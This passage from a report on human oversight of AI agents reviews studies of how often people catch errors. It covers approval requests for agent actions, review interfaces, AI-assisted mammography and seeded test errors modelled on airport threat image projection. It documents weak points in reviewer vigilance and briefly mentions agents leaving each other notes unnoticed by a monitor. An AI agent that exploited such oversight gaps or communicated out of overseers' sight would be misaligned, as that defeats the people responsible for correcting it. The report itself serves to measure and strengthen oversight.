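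A second group decided on only ten actions, which an AI model had picked out. The ten included all seven unrequested actions, so this was close to what critics of approval fatigue recommend. The group blocked 54% of the unrequested actions. The small difference from the first group may be chance, but asking less often did not visibly help. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about people who face hundreds.

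In a third arrangement, which Yan had expected to look attractive, participants wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the software asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions it showed them. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test that. Yan also put some later recruits straight into this group, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

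Catch rates depend on what the researcher counts as an error, and some of these errors were mild. In the group that had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action raises the group's catch rate to 68%.

The smallest study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), had 12 employees of a large technology firm judge answers from a web-browsing agent. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% correctly with the ordinary log of the agent's steps, and 77% with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the evidence.

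The breakdown of the results implies that the new interface did not help people catch more errors. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either version. The improvement came entirely from false alarms, which fell from two in 24 to none. People's confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The interface showed green check marks beside requirements that the agent had classified as met, including some that were not.

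| Study | Reviewers | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with Python skills | 28 of 71 (39%) | Not in the main results |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 142 of 238 (60%) | 6% |
| Yan, approving actions a model picked out | 44 people outside the software industry | 166 of 308 (54%) | 3% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, ordinary log | 12 technology employees | 13 of 24 (54%) | 2 of 24 |
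| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new interface | The same 12 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 0 of 24 |

These figures vary too much to average into a general human catch rate. In the Python study alone, the rate ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another. Anthropic's paid testers, who faced many more requests, did worse than any group in the table. The results rule out both the assumption that a willing person with time and information will catch nearly everything and the claim that reviewers are useless.

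Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) complain in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks. This could distort catch rates in either direction. One of the Python participants admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant, which would lower the catch rate. But errors were also far more common than most reviewers would see at work, which would raise it.

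A little evidence comes from real work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments run by a team of AI agents and a human. The human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that worker agents introduced. These shares appear to include only errors that someone eventually corrected, so they would be lower if they also included errors that everyone missed. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. A low share for the human is less worrying when other checks catch different errors.

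*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error that a reviewer could have found before the run failed. In most of those runs, no agent acted on it. But the collection included only failures, so it cannot show how often similar evidence appears in successful runs, where it would be a false alarm.

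### More cancers found, but whose errors?

The best-known good result for people working with AI comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. The AI group had no more false alarms. It had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

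This trial is stronger evidence than any of the laboratory studies that a person and an AI system can do better together than people did before. It does not show how often the radiologists caught the AI's errors, because it compared two whole methods of screening. Suppose the radiologists and the AI together found 805 of 1,000 cancers. That 80.5% could come about in several ways. The AI might have flagged exactly those 805, and the radiologists agreed with everything and caught none of its 195 misses. It might have flagged 700, and the radiologists found 105 of the other 300, a catch rate of 35%. Or it might have flagged 900, and the radiologists wrongly dismissed 95.

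A patient has good reason to care more about the total than about how much the radiologists and the AI each contributed. The catch rate starts to matter if the AI gets worse, for instance after a software update or when a hospital buys a different scanner. Radiologists who have been correcting the AI's errors may notice the change, but if they have mostly been agreeing with it, the extra errors will reach patients.

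The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that did measure accuracy separately when the AI was wrong. The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms and told them they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. These findings are compatible with the Swedish trial's, because an AI system that is seldom wrong can improve the overall result even if people rarely correct it.

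### Slipping false threats into the queue

Organisations can measure how often reviewers catch errors during ordinary work by adding known errors to their queue. Airports have done this for years with software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image.

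The catch rate is the number of planted threats detected divided by the number shown. A screener who detects 80 out of 100 has a measured rate of 80%, with a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. Measuring the rate with real errors would take much longer. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer would have to see about 100,000 actions to encounter 100 harmful ones, and someone would still have to identify the ones the reviewer missed.

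Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener allowed a rough comparison between screeners, provided the images were hard enough. Fair decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, required about 210 images per screener on average.

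As with OpenAI's monitor, a high catch rate means little without a false alarm rate, which the airport's system could not measure. It counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags contained oversized bottles or laptops that passengers should have taken out. To measure false alarms, an organisation also has to plant items it knows are harmless.

People miss more of what they seldom see, which distorts measurements of how often they catch errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts an early laboratory version of baggage screening in which cutting the share of bags with a threat from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Real bombs are much rarer than that, but the European airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags, so its figures measure how screeners perform when about one bag in 35 contains a threat. The screeners would probably get worse if the airport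 stopped planting threats.

Seeding changes the performance it measures. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this with 290 people who looked for cancerous cells in images on a commercial labelling platform. A third of the images came with feedback. The rest stood for the real work, and the share of cancerous cells in them stayed at 20%. When the researchers raised the share in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work but raised more false alarms.

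That may be a good trade. Suppose a reviewer sees 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and seeding raises the catch rate from 50% to 80% but the false alarm rate from 1% to 5%. The reviewer then stops three more harmful actions and about 400 more harmless ones, or about 133 needless stops for each extra catch. That would still be worth it at the costs in the example at the start of the report, but not for a user whose coding agent keeps halting.

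Adding reviewers is a less dependable way to catch rare errors. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, only 10% of cells were cancerous, and individuals missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Taking a majority vote raised the miss rate further. If each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of catching an error, and they err independently, a majority will catch it only 35% of the time. If any one of them can stop the action, the chance rises to 78%, though false alarms will also increase. Reviewers who all habitually expect no errors do not err independently, so the real gain would be smaller.

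A different problem arises when screeners know they are being tested, as they did at the airport. This can do harm only if they can tell planted images from real threats, since otherwise they have to look equally hard for both. Some planted images are easy to spot. Buser and colleagues report that screeners in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Screeners can also memorize the images. At the European airport, their detection rate rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

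The airport could partly check this because it also sent people through security with real prohibited items, without warning the screeners. In 1,184 of these covert tests of baggage screening, screeners found 79% of the items. They detected a larger share of the planted images, but those who did well on planted images also did better in the covert tests. Planted images are therefore a reasonable way to compare screeners, even though they overstate detection rates.

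AI companies could copy both methods. For approval requests, the software would insert a dangerous action and discard it if the reviewer approved it. Companies would need to replace the planted actions regularly, and reviewers should not be able to recognise them by their wording. On-call staff are harder to test because they see fewer alerts. At one planted alert a week, reaching 100 would take almost two years, so a company could measure how often a team catches errors, but hardly how often an individual does.

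Seeding also covers only errors that somebody has thought of. A company could plant an alert about network scanning and learn how many responders stop the test, but before May 2026, probably nobody at OpenAI would have thought to plant one about agents leaving each other notes.
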